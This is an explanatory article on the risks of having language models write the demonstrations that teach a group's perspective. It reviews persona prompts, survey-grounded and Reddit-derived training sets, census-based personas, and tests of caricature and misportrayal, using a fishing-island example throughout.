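# Risks of using language models to write the examples that teach a group's perspective

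## What does it mean for a model to write a group's examples?

Research on pluralistic alignment tries to build AI systems that can represent many people's values and views instead of one averaged set. It responds to a known skew in language models, the programs behind chat assistants. These models learn from very large collections of text, and Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, pointed to evidence that the models' views often lean male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. To make a model answer as retired farmers or Bengali speakers would, a developer has to show it how those people answer. Developers usually do this with demonstrations, which are example questions with answers that the model learns to imitate.

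Members of a group can write the examples that teach its perspective, but developers often use a language model instead because recruiting people is slow and expensive. The model that writes the examples is called the generator, and the model that learns from them is called the student (the same model can be both). Developers commonly give the generator a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person or as a member of a named group.

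### How a demonstration teaches

The simplest method puts demonstrations in the prompt, the text that a model reads before it answers. A developer places a few questions and answers ahead of the user's question, and the model answers in the same manner. The model itself does not change, and the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, built a system of this kind from the preferences of 544 people in four demographic groups. For each new question, their software looks for earlier examples on similar topics where the group's members largely agreed and had strong preferences. Chen and colleagues favour prompting partly because a developer can swap the examples when a group's values change, whereas a trained model often needs complete retraining. Models can also write the demonstrations used in prompts. *PICACO* (2025) includes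 a comparison method that uses answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of demonstrations written by people.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, makes a lasting change. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student's internal numbers to make the demonstrated answer to each question more likely. Formally, it minimises the average of −log p(answer | question) over all the demonstrations. This average is lowest when the student gives each answer as often as it appears in the demonstrations, so the student learns the mix of answers as well as their content. If nine in ten demonstrations support one side, then in the ideal case the student will take that side nine times in ten.

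Developers can also train on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same question with the better one marked. A common method, Direct Preference Optimization, keeps a frozen copy of the student. It measures how much more likely the student is than the copy to give the chosen answer, subtracts the same measure for the rejected answer, and trains the student to increase the difference.

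*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared a persona prompt with both kinds of training on 13 American demographic groups, including Republicans, women and people on low incomes. A model reworded questions from Pew Research Center surveys as chat messages and wrote replies arguing for each option. The reply that argued for the group's most common survey answer counted as chosen. These are grounded demonstrations, since their content comes from members of the group even though a model worded it.

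On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, four unmodified models matched the intended group 29.1% of the time on average. Naming the group in a one-line persona prompt raised that only slightly, to 30.2%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 37.7% and training on preference pairs to 40.6%. The comparison was uneven, because the prompt contained only a label while each fine-tuned student had at least 13,500 pairs, and Zhao and colleagues treat the prompt's score as a floor.

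### Three meanings of "faithful to the group"

Whether a demonstration is faithful depends on what the student should do with the group's disagreements. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims, and the review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the same division. To see how much the aims differ, suppose a survey asks the residents of a fishing island whether the harbour should admit cruise ships, and 60 percent say no while 40 percent say yes.

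Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the span of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Both island positions easily qualify. A faithful response sets out both, and it would look much the same if the split were 80 to 20. A response can fail by leaving a position out or by adding one that nobody on the island holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask for two figures, coverage (the share of people's positions that the response includes) and validity (the share of the included positions that people actually hold).

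Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts a requested perspective and gives answers that follow from it. The perspective is clear enough when the request is for "an islander who wants the ships", but much less clear when it is just for "an islander", since two islanders in five would reject the majority's reply. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that steering a model toward a population can leave such disagreement unresolved. Zhao and colleagues resolve it by scoring the student on the most common answer, so a student that always gives the majority's "no" gets a perfect score.

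Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as the population does. If we ask it the harbour question a hundred times, about sixty of its answers should be no. The student that always answers no fails this test badly, although it passes the modal test perfectly. Distributional pluralism also requires data on how the population's answers split, and Sorensen and colleagues note that for many open-ended questions it is unclear whether anyone has such data.

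Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 studies by aim and by the population they refer to, placing some under several headings. Distributional pluralism has 18 entries, steerable pluralism 16 and Overton pluralism 4.

### One question, two sets of answers

Suppose a developer collects ten demonstrations on the island. Six residents say no. Two of them fear for the fishing grounds, two expect rents to rise, one dislikes crowds, and one has nothing against ships but suspects that the mayor's cousin will get the pier contract. The four who say yes are a fisherman who sells to restaurants, a shopkeeper, a mother whose sons left to find work, and a nurse who hopes that harbour fees will keep the clinic open.

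A second developer, who never visits the island, gives a generator the instruction "Answer as a resident of a traditional fishing island" and runs it ten times. Suppose all ten answers are no, and all ten are based on the sea, the ancestors and a way of life under threat.

The generator's set gets a perfect score if it is judged only by the most common answer. Its Overton coverage is one position out of two, and it overstates the majority's share by 40 percentage points. A student fine-tuned on the set will tend to repeat that error, because supervised fine-tuning reproduces the mix in the training set. The reasons in the examples are also wrong, which nobody could detect by counting yes and no answers. Telling the generator to write six refusals and four acceptances would correct the proportions, but the developer would first have to get those numbers from islanders, and the examples would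 still not mention the mayor's cousin.

Real generators may do better or worse than this invented one, but the example shows how little information the instruction contains. Wu and Bodhwani call a label alone weak evidence of how opinion divides within a group, and they warn against treating a plausible synthetic persona as equivalent to a sampled respondent.

Grounding does not guarantee that the minority's view is preserved either. If Zhao and colleagues' method were applied to the island, every chosen answer would be a no, and the yes answers would appear in the training set only as the rejected answers in pairs. They wanted to build a chat assistant that takes one stance per conversation, and they do not claim to reproduce the spread of views within a group.

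### Why developers use generators

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants in research and AI development with language models. Thirteen were papers and three were commercial products. Fourteen of the 16 cited speed and scale, eight cited cost, eight cited the chance to add demographic diversity to a dataset, and six cited the protection of participants, for instance from the unpleasant work of provoking a model into harmful output.

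Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of a preference pair for training helpful assistants at about $1.30 if people label it and about one cent if a model makes it. A hundred dollars buys 76 human-labelled pairs or nearly 10,000 model-made ones. The human figure is an estimate based on an earlier project's spending on crowdworkers, and it covers only labour. On helpfulness, student models trained on the model-made pairs did at least as well as those trained on human data at every budget up to $1,000. Human data did better only at $13,000, and then for two students out of three. But neither of the study's two tasks, helpfulness and summarisation, involves a particular group's opinions. The study is therefore good evidence about price and general assistant training, but poor evidence that a one-cent pair can faithfully represent a group's perspective.

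Finding the right people can be a bigger obstacle than money. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 people through the online platform Prolific for about £14,850, which many companies could afford. But it required fluent English, and in some countries so few eligible participants were active that it could not balance the sample by gender without compromising their privacy.

Recruiting people from particular communities takes further work. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They screened candidates on nationality, ethnicity, residence, main language, family background and self-described identity, then sampled across age, gender, region and ethnicity to cover differences within each culture.

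For some groups, little material exists. Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) wrote in *CultureLLM* that cultural data is scarce and expensive, so they had GPT-4 reword 50 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Fine-tuning a model for one culture then cost about $6. *Emulating Public Opinion* (2025), a study of Chile, similarly argues that synthetic respondents can stand in for samples that are hard to obtain, if researchers construct and validate them properly.

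But groups that survey companies struggle to reach are often thinly represented in training text too, and Li and colleagues observe that models lack knowledge of these cultures. A generator may therefore have the least information about the groups for which developers most want its help.

### Stereotypes, flattening and accumulation

These savings count only if model-written answers can do the job of human ones. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) says that, in research, replacing participants with a model is valid only if it leads to the same conclusions as real participants would. Its test, on how accurate people judged political headlines to be, produced a mixed result. For demonstrations, the doubts concern stereotypes, lost disagreement and what happens over time.

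A model given only a group's name has to fill in the rest from what its training text associates with that name, and outsiders may have written much of that text. Yao and colleagues warn that answers produced from profiles reflect a model's simulation instead of members' judgments, and may reproduce stereotypes. In 2024, Li and colleagues also expected that prompting a model directly for cultural data could give wrong results, so they had GPT-4 reword a survey's questions and kept the answers that people had given.

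Flattening is the loss of differences in opinion and experience within a group. It can occur without any stereotype. Ten islanders who all object to rising rents would be believable, and their grievance would be real, but the four who want the ships would be missing. Sorensen and colleagues think the danger grows when developers define a group too broadly. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that developers often promote synthetic data as a source of diversity, even though such datasets can contain less real variation than human-written ones.

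Small losses may add up when trained models write the next round of examples. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes model-written text as converging on the most common patterns and losing more variety each time a new model trains on an earlier model's output, though some evidence suggests that mixing in enough human text limits the damage. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) adds that if people publish synthetic survey answers as equivalent to human ones, later models will train on them, and the answers will also end up in the human data that researchers compare models against. Comparing model and human answers could then no longer reveal the original faults.

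## How are these training sets made?

To generate training examples, a developer may give a language model only a group's name and let it invent the rest, or give it thousands of posts by the group's members to condense. Other methods start from census tables, survey answers, or principles written by members of the public. People contribute the least in their own words when the developer supplies only a name, and the most when the developer supplies posts. This difference matters because the model fills in whatever people do not supply.

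### A group's name and little else

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) tried to teach small models the values of Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico through conversations in which nobody from those countries took part. They borrowed the idea from research on how children absorb a culture by watching and imitating adults, but used a larger model in place of the adults.

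GPT-4 first adapted a stock of social scenes to each country, so that a bar in London might become a teahouse in Suzhou. Each scene had two characters with private goals, played by two copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The models' instructions went slightly beyond a label by including phrases that summarised the country's scores in cross-national research, such as "highly hierarchical" and "moderately collective" for China. GPT-4 rated every conversation for general quality and cultural fit, and Liu and colleagues discarded those it confidently rated as bad. That left 509 conversations, between 69 and 143 per country. Finally, a model annotated each turn with the speaker's intention and any cultural expectation behind it. The student models learned to continue the conversations and to explain the intentions.

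In one of these conversations, a 35-year-old security guard in a Chinese shopping mall tells a 45-year-old tourist where the toilet is and offers to walk them there. The accompanying note attributes the offer to respect for an older person, "as is customary in Chinese culture". A guard in Manchester might well make the same offer, but a student model trained on this example learns to treat it as a Chinese trait.

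Liu and colleagues tested the students on 44 World Values Survey questions about social values. Each student answered as 1,000 real respondents per country. The prompt gave each respondent's age, education, occupation and other details. The main score measures the gap between the student's answers and the survey's. For each question, it adds up p × log(p/q) over the answer options, where p is the option's share of the student's answers and q is its share of the survey's. A score of 0 means a perfect match.

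Training reduced this gap from 0.60 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the student's accuracy on individual respondents' answers rose from 32% to 40%. Five other students improved by less, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse (from 0.482 to 0.488). The untrained Qwen was still closer to the survey than the trained Llama, so a developer would have gained more by choosing Qwen than by training Llama. The conversations themselves had some effect, since training Llama on dialogues about mathematics or Wikipedia facts changed little.

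Liu and colleagues warn that their conversations may contain stereotypes and caricatures, which exaggerate what sets a group apart. Their survey test could not detect these, because multiple-choice answers do not show how a student talks. In a small human check, two people from each country judged the intentions noted in five conversations. They accepted 92% of the cultural explanations for Japan but only 61% for Germany. When people rated whole conversations, they sometimes gave the same conversation opposite verdicts.

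A more recent method keeps real questions and has a model work out the group's answers. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) searched for these answers with a base model, one trained only to predict text and not yet turned into an assistant. The search starts with the group's name, a list of survey questions and random answers. It then tries changes to the answers and mostly keeps those that make each answer easier to predict from all the others. Early on, it accepts some changes for the worse so that it does not settle too soon on a poor set of answers. The finished questions and answers go into an assistant's prompt as demonstrations.

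These invented answers worked about as well as real ones. Llama 3.1 70B predicted a country's most common answer to new questions 71.7% of the time with invented demonstrations and 71.2% of the time with demonstrations that used the real majority answers. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When Mahbub and colleagues made the invented answers less consistent but kept the set equally accurate, scores fell by about eight points on both tests. Consistency therefore mattered more than accuracy, which is somewhat concerning because stereotypes are also consistent.

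The benefits were also uneven. Scores rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and dropped for Brazil. They rose for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, perhaps because Independents' answers follow a single pattern less closely. Searching for answers that predict one another describes a group as if it were one coherent person, which few groups resemble.

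### Census figures and invented lives

Nemotron-Personas, a collection published by the chip company NVIDIA, uses data about a country's population to create fictional people. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the software behind the collection, describes how the company created the one million people in the American edition. A statistical model based on census tables and name records generates each person's basic attributes, and the software adds a personality description. A language model then writes a profile, and a second model call turns it into short descriptions for particular contexts. In the Korean edition, for example, these descriptions cover each person's work, family, travel, food, sport and taste in the arts.

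The language model could not produce a realistic population without the statistics. When NVIDIA had a model try, even the distribution of ages did not match the real one.

Two independent audits of the Korean edition show the extent of this grounding. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared the edition's mix of sex, age group and province with the April 2026 population register. Half the sum of the absolute differences across all 204 combinations was 1.81 percentage points. The share of any subgroup defined by those three attributes, such as women over 70 in Seoul, therefore differs from the register by at most that much. A random survey of about 2,900 people has a similar margin of error.

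Checking only the personas' age, sex and region would miss errors involving occupation and military service. NVIDIA's documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study influence a persona's occupation independently of one another. Bae (2026) checked the effects of this against official data in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*. In male-dominated occupations, the share of women among the personas was two to three times the real share. The share working as plant and machine operators differs by 14.8 percentage points between real engineering and humanities graduates, but differed by only 1 point among the personas. The personas' rate of military service stayed between 1.1% and 1.7% across ages, whereas South Korea's conscription figures gave a baseline of 26% to 29%.

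Even perfect census figures would leave a larger gap, because a census does not record what people think. On the fishing island, it would give the right number of shopkeepers and nurses, but the generator would still have to guess how they feel about cruise ships. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) tested such guesses by giving about 8,000 of the Korean personas to each of two models and asking which digital services the personas used. The models' estimates differed from the results of a national survey by 14 to 19 percentage points on average. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash relied on a stereotype about age, while EXAONE, a Korean model from LG, showed a pattern consistent with answering yes too readily. Both had received the same profiles, so the errors came at least partly from the models.

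### Survey answers in new wording

Survey answers do record what people think. For CultureLLM, the rewording method described above, Li and colleagues kept survey answers from nine cultures and had GPT-4 create more questions by rewording the originals.

One question asks whether people agree that making their parents proud has been a main goal in their lives. GPT-4 rewrote it several times with different sentence structures. Software converted each version into a list of numbers representing its meaning and dropped those that were not similar enough to the original. It then replaced individual words with synonyms from GPT-4 and checked the similarity again. With five sentence patterns per question and two versions of each pattern, 50 questions became 500. The training sets for the Arabic and Korean models paired these versions with the Arabic and Korean answers, respectively.

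Rewording can change what a question means. One of Li and colleagues' examples rewords a goal as to "bring vanity to my parents", and the survey's respondents never answered that. Such changes are probably uncommon, since 50 people rated the similarity of 100 sampled pairs of original and reworded questions at an average of 4.6 out of 5.

A bigger problem is that each culture gets only one answer per question, the average over all respondents. Where several countries share a language, Li and colleagues also averaged across countries, so Jordan and Iraq together represent Arabic culture. If six islanders were strongly against the ships and four strongly in favour, their average on a five-point scale would fall near the middle, a position none of them holds. The data would also leave out their reasons. Wu and Bodhwani point out that respondents cannot choose a view that isn't listed, and no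 questionnaire would list the mayor's cousin as an option.

CultureLLM improved GPT-3.5, its main student, by 8.1% on average, but almost all of the 59 test sets involved detecting content such as hate speech, offensive language and spam in nine languages. That improvement is useful for moderating content, but it is little evidence of whether the student answers questions as Koreans or Bengalis would. Performance on most tasks rose up to 500 generated examples and fell when Li and colleagues used 1,000, which is plausible if new wording adds no new opinions.

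Later methods preserve more of the survey. Wu and Bodhwani describe several that train the student on the full distribution of answers to each question, and Zhao and colleagues turned survey answers into preference pairs.

### Principles from the public

People can also write the rules a model uses to judge answers. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project announced in 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans how an AI system should behave. Participants submitted short statements on Polis, an online platform, and voted on one another's. The organisers turned statements with wide support into a list of principles, called a constitution.

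The training method, Constitutional AI, already existed, with principles chosen by Anthropic's staff. A model writes two answers to a question, and a judge model picks the one that better follows a principle from the list. The model being trained then learns from these preferences. Members of the public don't see the answers or the judge model's choices.

The public contributes whole sentences rather than ticks on a survey, but those sentences are further removed from any single demonstration. A principle such as "the harbour should serve the people who live here" would win votes from both sides of the island's dispute over cruise ships. The judge would then have to decide, without guidance from those votes, whether an answer that welcomes cruise ships follows the principle. Statements with wide support often leave the dispute unresolved. Mahbub and colleagues note that Constitutional AI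 itself needs worked examples to put its principles into practice.

The project sought common ground for a general assistant, so this is not necessarily a flaw. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) classes the project as a way of aggregating the public's views. But Wu and Bodhwani caution against assuming that a collective constitution preserves the full range of disagreement, so it is a poor fit for a developer who wants the student to speak as one particular group.

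### The community's own posts

Some groups have already written down what they think, in discussions among their members. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) collected posts and comments from 2019 to 2022 on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of forums called subreddits. It used five political forums, from r/Liberal to r/AskThe_Donald, and three about diet, one of them a support forum for people with eating disorders. The members did not know that a model would learn from what they wrote.

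The first step is to sort the posts by topic. A program called BERTopic turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups posts with similar numbers and describes each group by its typical words, such as "ballots, fraud, election, voter". Of these topics, He and colleagues kept only those that all the forums in a domain, or all but one, discussed. This left 41 topics about politics and 148 about diet.

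The second step divides the posts into chunks of 50, each drawn at random from one forum's posts on one topic. Each forum contributes at most five chunks per topic. Because of this limit, at most 10,250 of r/Conservative's about 2.4 million posts and comments (less than half a percent) could reach the generator.

In the third step, GPT-4o reads one chunk from each forum side by side and writes questions on the topic, with an answer for every forum. Its instructions are to echo the posts in its answers and not to rely on what it already knows about the forums. The prompt also calls for questions that would "trigger different responses" from different forums, and limits each open-ended answer to fewer than 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. For example, one question is how the government should tax legal marijuana. GPT-4o's answer for r/Liberal is to spend the money on public services and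 health, while its answer for r/Anarcho_Capitalism is to have little or no tax.

Each request produced three open-ended questions, which became demonstrations, and two multiple-choice questions, which He and colleagues set aside for testing. Each political forum got 234 to 303 demonstrations, and each diet forum got 870 to 1,032. GPT-4o cost about $2 for politics and about $5 for diet.

These are grounded demonstrations, and of the methods here, this one is the most likely to pick up the mayor's cousin, because an islander might well complain about him online. But the complaint would have to be among the 50 posts in a chunk and still be there after the material is condensed into a single short answer for the whole forum. The request for contrast also makes the complaint less likely to be included, since a grievance that every forum shares makes a poor question. He and colleagues acknowledge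 that the method may exclude members with minority views.

In the last step, He and colleagues fine-tuned a separate student model for each forum on 85% of the material. They tested the students on multiple-choice questions from the other 15%. For comparison, they gave models that had not been fine-tuned either 300 relevant posts or just the forum's name. In a second version of the test, the training and test questions shared no topics. The table gives the average percentage of answers that matched the key, and guessing would score 25%.

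| Domain and test topics | Student | 300 posts in prompt | Forum named in prompt | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, may overlap | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 | 61.6 | 60.2 | 63.0 |
| Politics, may overlap | GPT-3.5 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Politics, unseen | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 60.9 |
| Politics, unseen | GPT-3.5 | 50.1 | 64.2 | 62.6 | 66.5 |
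| Diet, may overlap | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 67.8 |
| Diet, may overlap | GPT-3.5 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 65.7 |
| Diet, unseen | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3 | 58.9 | 61.3 | 60.3 |
| Diet, unseen | GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 62.6 |

Fine-tuning easily beat putting posts in the prompt, but the latter was a weak baseline for Llama because the long prompt often made it produce irrelevant text. Naming the subreddit in the prompt is the more informative comparison. On political questions, Llama scored 60.2% after fine-tuning and 61.6% when the prompt named the subreddit. On unseen topics, it scored 55.5% after fine-tuning and 54.9% with the subreddit named. Only GPT-3.5 showed a large benefit from fine-tuning alone, and only on overlapping political topics.

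Differences of a point or two mean little because each political forum had only about 24 to 30 test questions, so one question moved a forum's score by three or four points. Fine-tuning and naming together did best in all four political comparisons, beating naming alone by up to 9 points. The students therefore probably learned something from the demonstrations that they did not get from the name. In the diet forums, the combination never did best.

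### The generator also wrote the test

All these percentages measure agreement with GPT-4o, which wrote the demonstrations, the test questions and the answer key from the same forums' posts and with the same instructions. If GPT-4o consistently portrays r/Conservative as more hostile to some policy than its members are, both the demonstrations and the answer key will contain that error, and a student that learns it will score higher. The test cannot distinguish a student that has learned the community's views from one that has learned GPT-4o's version of them.

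He and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the students' accuracy. They say they could not find another model that produced data of the same quality, and call the key's answers "semi-ground truths". The key also allows only one right answer per forum, so a student gets no credit for reflecting a split within the forum.

Some of the questions have little to do with a community's perspective. One is about what rate of weight loss is realistic, with options from half a pound to six pounds a week. A model can answer that from general knowledge, whichever forum it is supposed to represent.

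To remedy this, He and colleagues tried putting the questions to the communities themselves, but moderators removed their posts at once and some forums banned their accounts. The researchers then turned to seven annotators, four who follow political news closely and three who know a lot about diets. The annotators searched each forum for relevant posts and then answered a sample of the questions (20 for politics and 10 for diet) as they thought its members would.

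In the political forums, their answers matched GPT-4o's key on 75% of questions for r/Liberal, 65% for r/Anarcho_Capitalism, and 55% for both r/Conservative and r/AskThe_Donald. Nobody checked r/NeutralPolitics. In the diet forums, agreement was 70% for r/keto, 60% for r/WeightLossAdvice, and 50% for r/EDAnonymous, the eating-disorder forum.

He and colleagues describe this as strong agreement for most of the forums. It is well above chance but too low for an answer key. A student that reproduced the key perfectly for r/Conservative would have matched the annotators on only 11 of their 20 questions. The annotators may have been wrong on some of the other nine, since they were outside observers too, and with so few questions the percentages are rough. But the differences between Llama's scores with and without fine-tuning are far smaller than the disagreement over the right answers.

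### Methods in use in 2026

The models in the 2024 experiments are now obsolete, but researchers still use the same kinds of starting material. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) searches the web for general cultural topics and has a model turn the results into training examples. People wrote those pages, but not necessarily people from the culture in question. The searches are all in English, which may favour pages meant for outsiders.

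Other recent work uses no training set. The method in *Demographic Pluralism* (September 2026) has a model produce the perspectives of different demographic groups when it answers, then combines the resulting predictions. Because it needs no data on how opinions are distributed, the method is easy to apply to a new question, but the model has only each group's label to work from.

Nemotron-Personas is the clearest example of a persona collection used in training released models. By August 2026 it had 410,000 downloads and ten datasets, covering regions with about 2.4 billion people. NVIDIA used it in training its Nemotron 3 models, and the American research institute Ai2 used it to generate about 220,000 instruction examples for each of the training mixtures behind its Olmo 3 Think models. The Japanese company NTT DATA used the collection's Japanese dataset to help expand 450 legal examples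 into more than 138,000.

Most of these projects use personas to vary the users in examples that teach skills such as following instructions or operating software tools, rather than to teach a group's perspective. An inaccurate persona may do little harm there. But Ziems and colleagues note that developers also use personas to generate dialogues and preference data, including data for personalising assistants, and a wrong guess in that data about what someone believes becomes part of what the student learns.

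## Do the examples caricature the group?

A language model that has to guess what a group thinks may produce a stereotype, a caricature or a misportrayal. A stereotype is a generalisation about a social category, such as the idea that islanders fish for a living. A caricature exaggerates what sets a group apart at the expense of answering the question, as when an islander who is asked which laptop to buy talks about salt air and the ancestors. A misportrayal is closer to how outsiders imagine a group than to how its members describe themselves. For example, holidaymakers might describe island life as slow and peaceful, while residents would complain about cancelled ferries.

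Stereotype, caricature and misportrayal often occur together, but they don't have to. A fisherman who gives sensible advice about laptops fits the stereotype of an islander without being a caricature, and a misportrayal can be entirely flattering. Researchers can look for caricature by comparing a model's texts with one another, but to find misportrayal they need answers from both members of the group and outsiders.

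### A test for caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) presents a test based on a definition from the study of drawn caricature, in which a caricature exaggerates the features that distinguish its subject from everyone else. The test checks both whether features are exaggerated and whether those features are distinctive.

The method begins with two sets of default texts. For one set, the prompt gives a topic but no particular persona, as in "A person posted the following comment on cars to an online forum". For the other, the prompt gives a persona, such as a nonbinary person, but no topic, so the model writes whatever it associates with that persona. The model then writes the texts to be tested from prompts that give both the persona and the topic.

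The next step is to test whether the persona changes the comments. As in the filtering and sorting methods described earlier, software represents each text's meaning as numbers. A classifier (a program that learns to sort items into categories) learns from 80% of the texts to tell the persona's comments on cars from those of "a person", then sorts the remaining 20%. If it does no better than chance, about 50% correct, the comments cannot be caricatures. High accuracy isn't a fault in itself, because groups do differ on some topics.

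The last step measures exaggeration. It first finds the words that are statistically significantly more common in one default set than in the other. For a nonbinary persona and cars, the persona words might include "gender" and "identity", and the topic words "engine" and "mileage". Each word is represented by a list of numbers, averaged over the sentences that contain it. Subtracting the topic words' average from the persona words' average gives an axis from the topic to the persona. A text's position on this axis is its cosine similarity to the axis, a number between −1 and 1 that is higher the more closely the text points toward the persona.

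Positions on different axes are hard to compare, so Cheng and colleagues rescale them:

exaggeration = (c(persona and topic) − c(topic only)) ÷ (c(persona only) − c(topic only))

Here c is the average position of a set of texts. A score of 0 means the persona's comments are as close to the topic as anyone's, and a score of 1 means they are no closer than comments written without an assigned topic.

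Suppose a generator writes 100 comments on buying a laptop as "an islander", and their average position is 0.10. Comments on laptops by "a person" average −0.20, and an islander's comments on no set topic average 0.30. The score is (0.10 + 0.20) ÷ (0.30 + 0.20), or 0.6, so the islander's laptop comments are 60% of the way from an ordinary remark about laptops to the generator's stock islander. If they had averaged −0.15, the score would be 0.1, which might mean advice about laptops with a passing complaint about the island's internet connection.

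### Which personas and topics produce caricature

Cheng and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They used 15 personas: five racial or ethnic groups, three genders, three political leanings, three ages and the neutral "person". GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each combination of persona, topic and setting. The forum setting had 30 topics, each with a general and a specific version. In the interview setting, GPT-4 gave open-ended answers, as each persona, to 30 contentious questions from Pew surveys.

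The classifier distinguished every persona from "a person" more often than chance. In the interviews, its average accuracy was above 95% for every persona. In the forum, it was least accurate for "man" and "woman".

Exaggeration varied much more. In the forum, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average scores. In the interviews, the 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona in the top five. The male and female personas had the lowest scores. The Asian persona also scored fairly low, which surprised Cheng and colleagues and suggests that a group's marginal position doesn't fully predict how a model treats it.

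The difference is plain in the texts. When writing about reading guitar music, GPT-4's nonbinary persona described music as a universal language free of gender norms, while the man persona praised a guide for its clear steps. When writing about cars, the nonbinary persona discussed custom number plates as self-expression, while the man persona was pleased with the fuel economy of a Honda Civic.

General topics such as philosophy and religion, health, and relationships produced the most caricature. To check this, Cheng and colleagues wrote versions of the health topic at five levels of detail, from the single word "health" to a question about the best thing someone had done for their mental health during a very dark period. Exaggeration fell as the topic became more specific. Uncontroversial topics also produced more exaggeration than controversial ones.

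A developer can reduce caricature by choosing questions about specific issues rather than about the group. "Should the clinic open on Saturdays?" gives the model a specific issue to discuss, while "What do islanders think about health?" leaves it little to discuss except islanders.

A low exaggeration score does not rule out stereotypes. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no set topic, one comment praised a new vacuum cleaner for making her cleaning routine easier. Cheng and colleagues found this focus on housework, along with other gender stereotypes, only in the texts written as women, yet the "woman" persona had low scores. The score measures how far a text moves toward the model's stock portrait of a group, not whether that portrait is fair. A stereotype that suits the topic, such as a woman choosing a car for the school run, could easily pass as a normal answer.

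A high score also has a limit, because the test compares the model's text only with other text from the same model. It includes no comments written by real nonbinary guitarists. The score shows that the persona dominated the text, but we would need writing from real members to find out whether they would write differently.

Reading a sample of the texts cannot reliably replace either kind of test. Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research in which people were more likely to believe stereotypes about groups they had little personal experience of, so a developer who has never visited the island may find the caricature convincing.

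### Comparing the model with members and outsiders

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States to test for misportrayal. They recruited 200 people for each of 16 identities, which covered race, gender, combinations of the two, generation and disability. Half of each 200 belonged to the group and answered for themselves, and the other half were outsiders who answered as they thought a member would.

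Four models answered the same questions after the instruction "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America." They were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, a small version of Meta's Llama 2, and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, an open model whose developer had removed moralising answers from its training data. Each model gave 100 answers to each question for each identity in July and August 2023.

One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Two others were about political issues, such as immigration or gun regulation, which the researchers chose because opinion on them varied most with the identity in question. People and models also did annotation tasks, in which they either reworded complaints in a positive way or judged whether messages were toxic. All responses were free text, and the researchers deleted words that named the identity so that an opening such as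 "As a woman" could not affect the comparison.

They then measured whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders'. Two of their six measures compared wording and two compared meaning. In each pair, one measure averaged the distance to all the human answers and the other used only the distance to the nearest one. The last two measures placed every answer on a five-point scale (for the first question, how hard life sounded) and compared the results. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per identity for each question.

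On what life is like for the group, the models were significantly closer to outsiders than to group members in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for nonbinary people. These were the only identities for which most measures placed the models closer to outsiders across all four.

The political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models were closer to outsiders than to group members in 32 comparisons for nonbinary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women. For White people the figure dropped to 15, so a persona that represents a group's experience poorly can still represent its politics better.

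In one answer on immigration, for example, GPT-4 took the role of a person with impaired vision and explained that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border and relied on "sounds, words, and feelings" instead. A sighted person imagining blindness might well start with not being able to see the border, but that hardly affects a blind person's opinion of border policy.

The annotation tasks showed no misportrayal. Different personas gave nearly the same answers, and so did people with different identities. Personas may therefore be safer to use for narrow labelling tasks, although a persona that doesn't change the answers contributes little of a group's perspective.

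### How strong the evidence of misportrayal is

The figure of 18 out of 24 is less decisive than it looks, because all six measures examine the same 100 answers from each model, so the 18 results are not independent. The figure also counts significant differences without showing how large they are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that members and outsiders often did not differ significantly, so a model can be closer to the outsiders without being far from the members.

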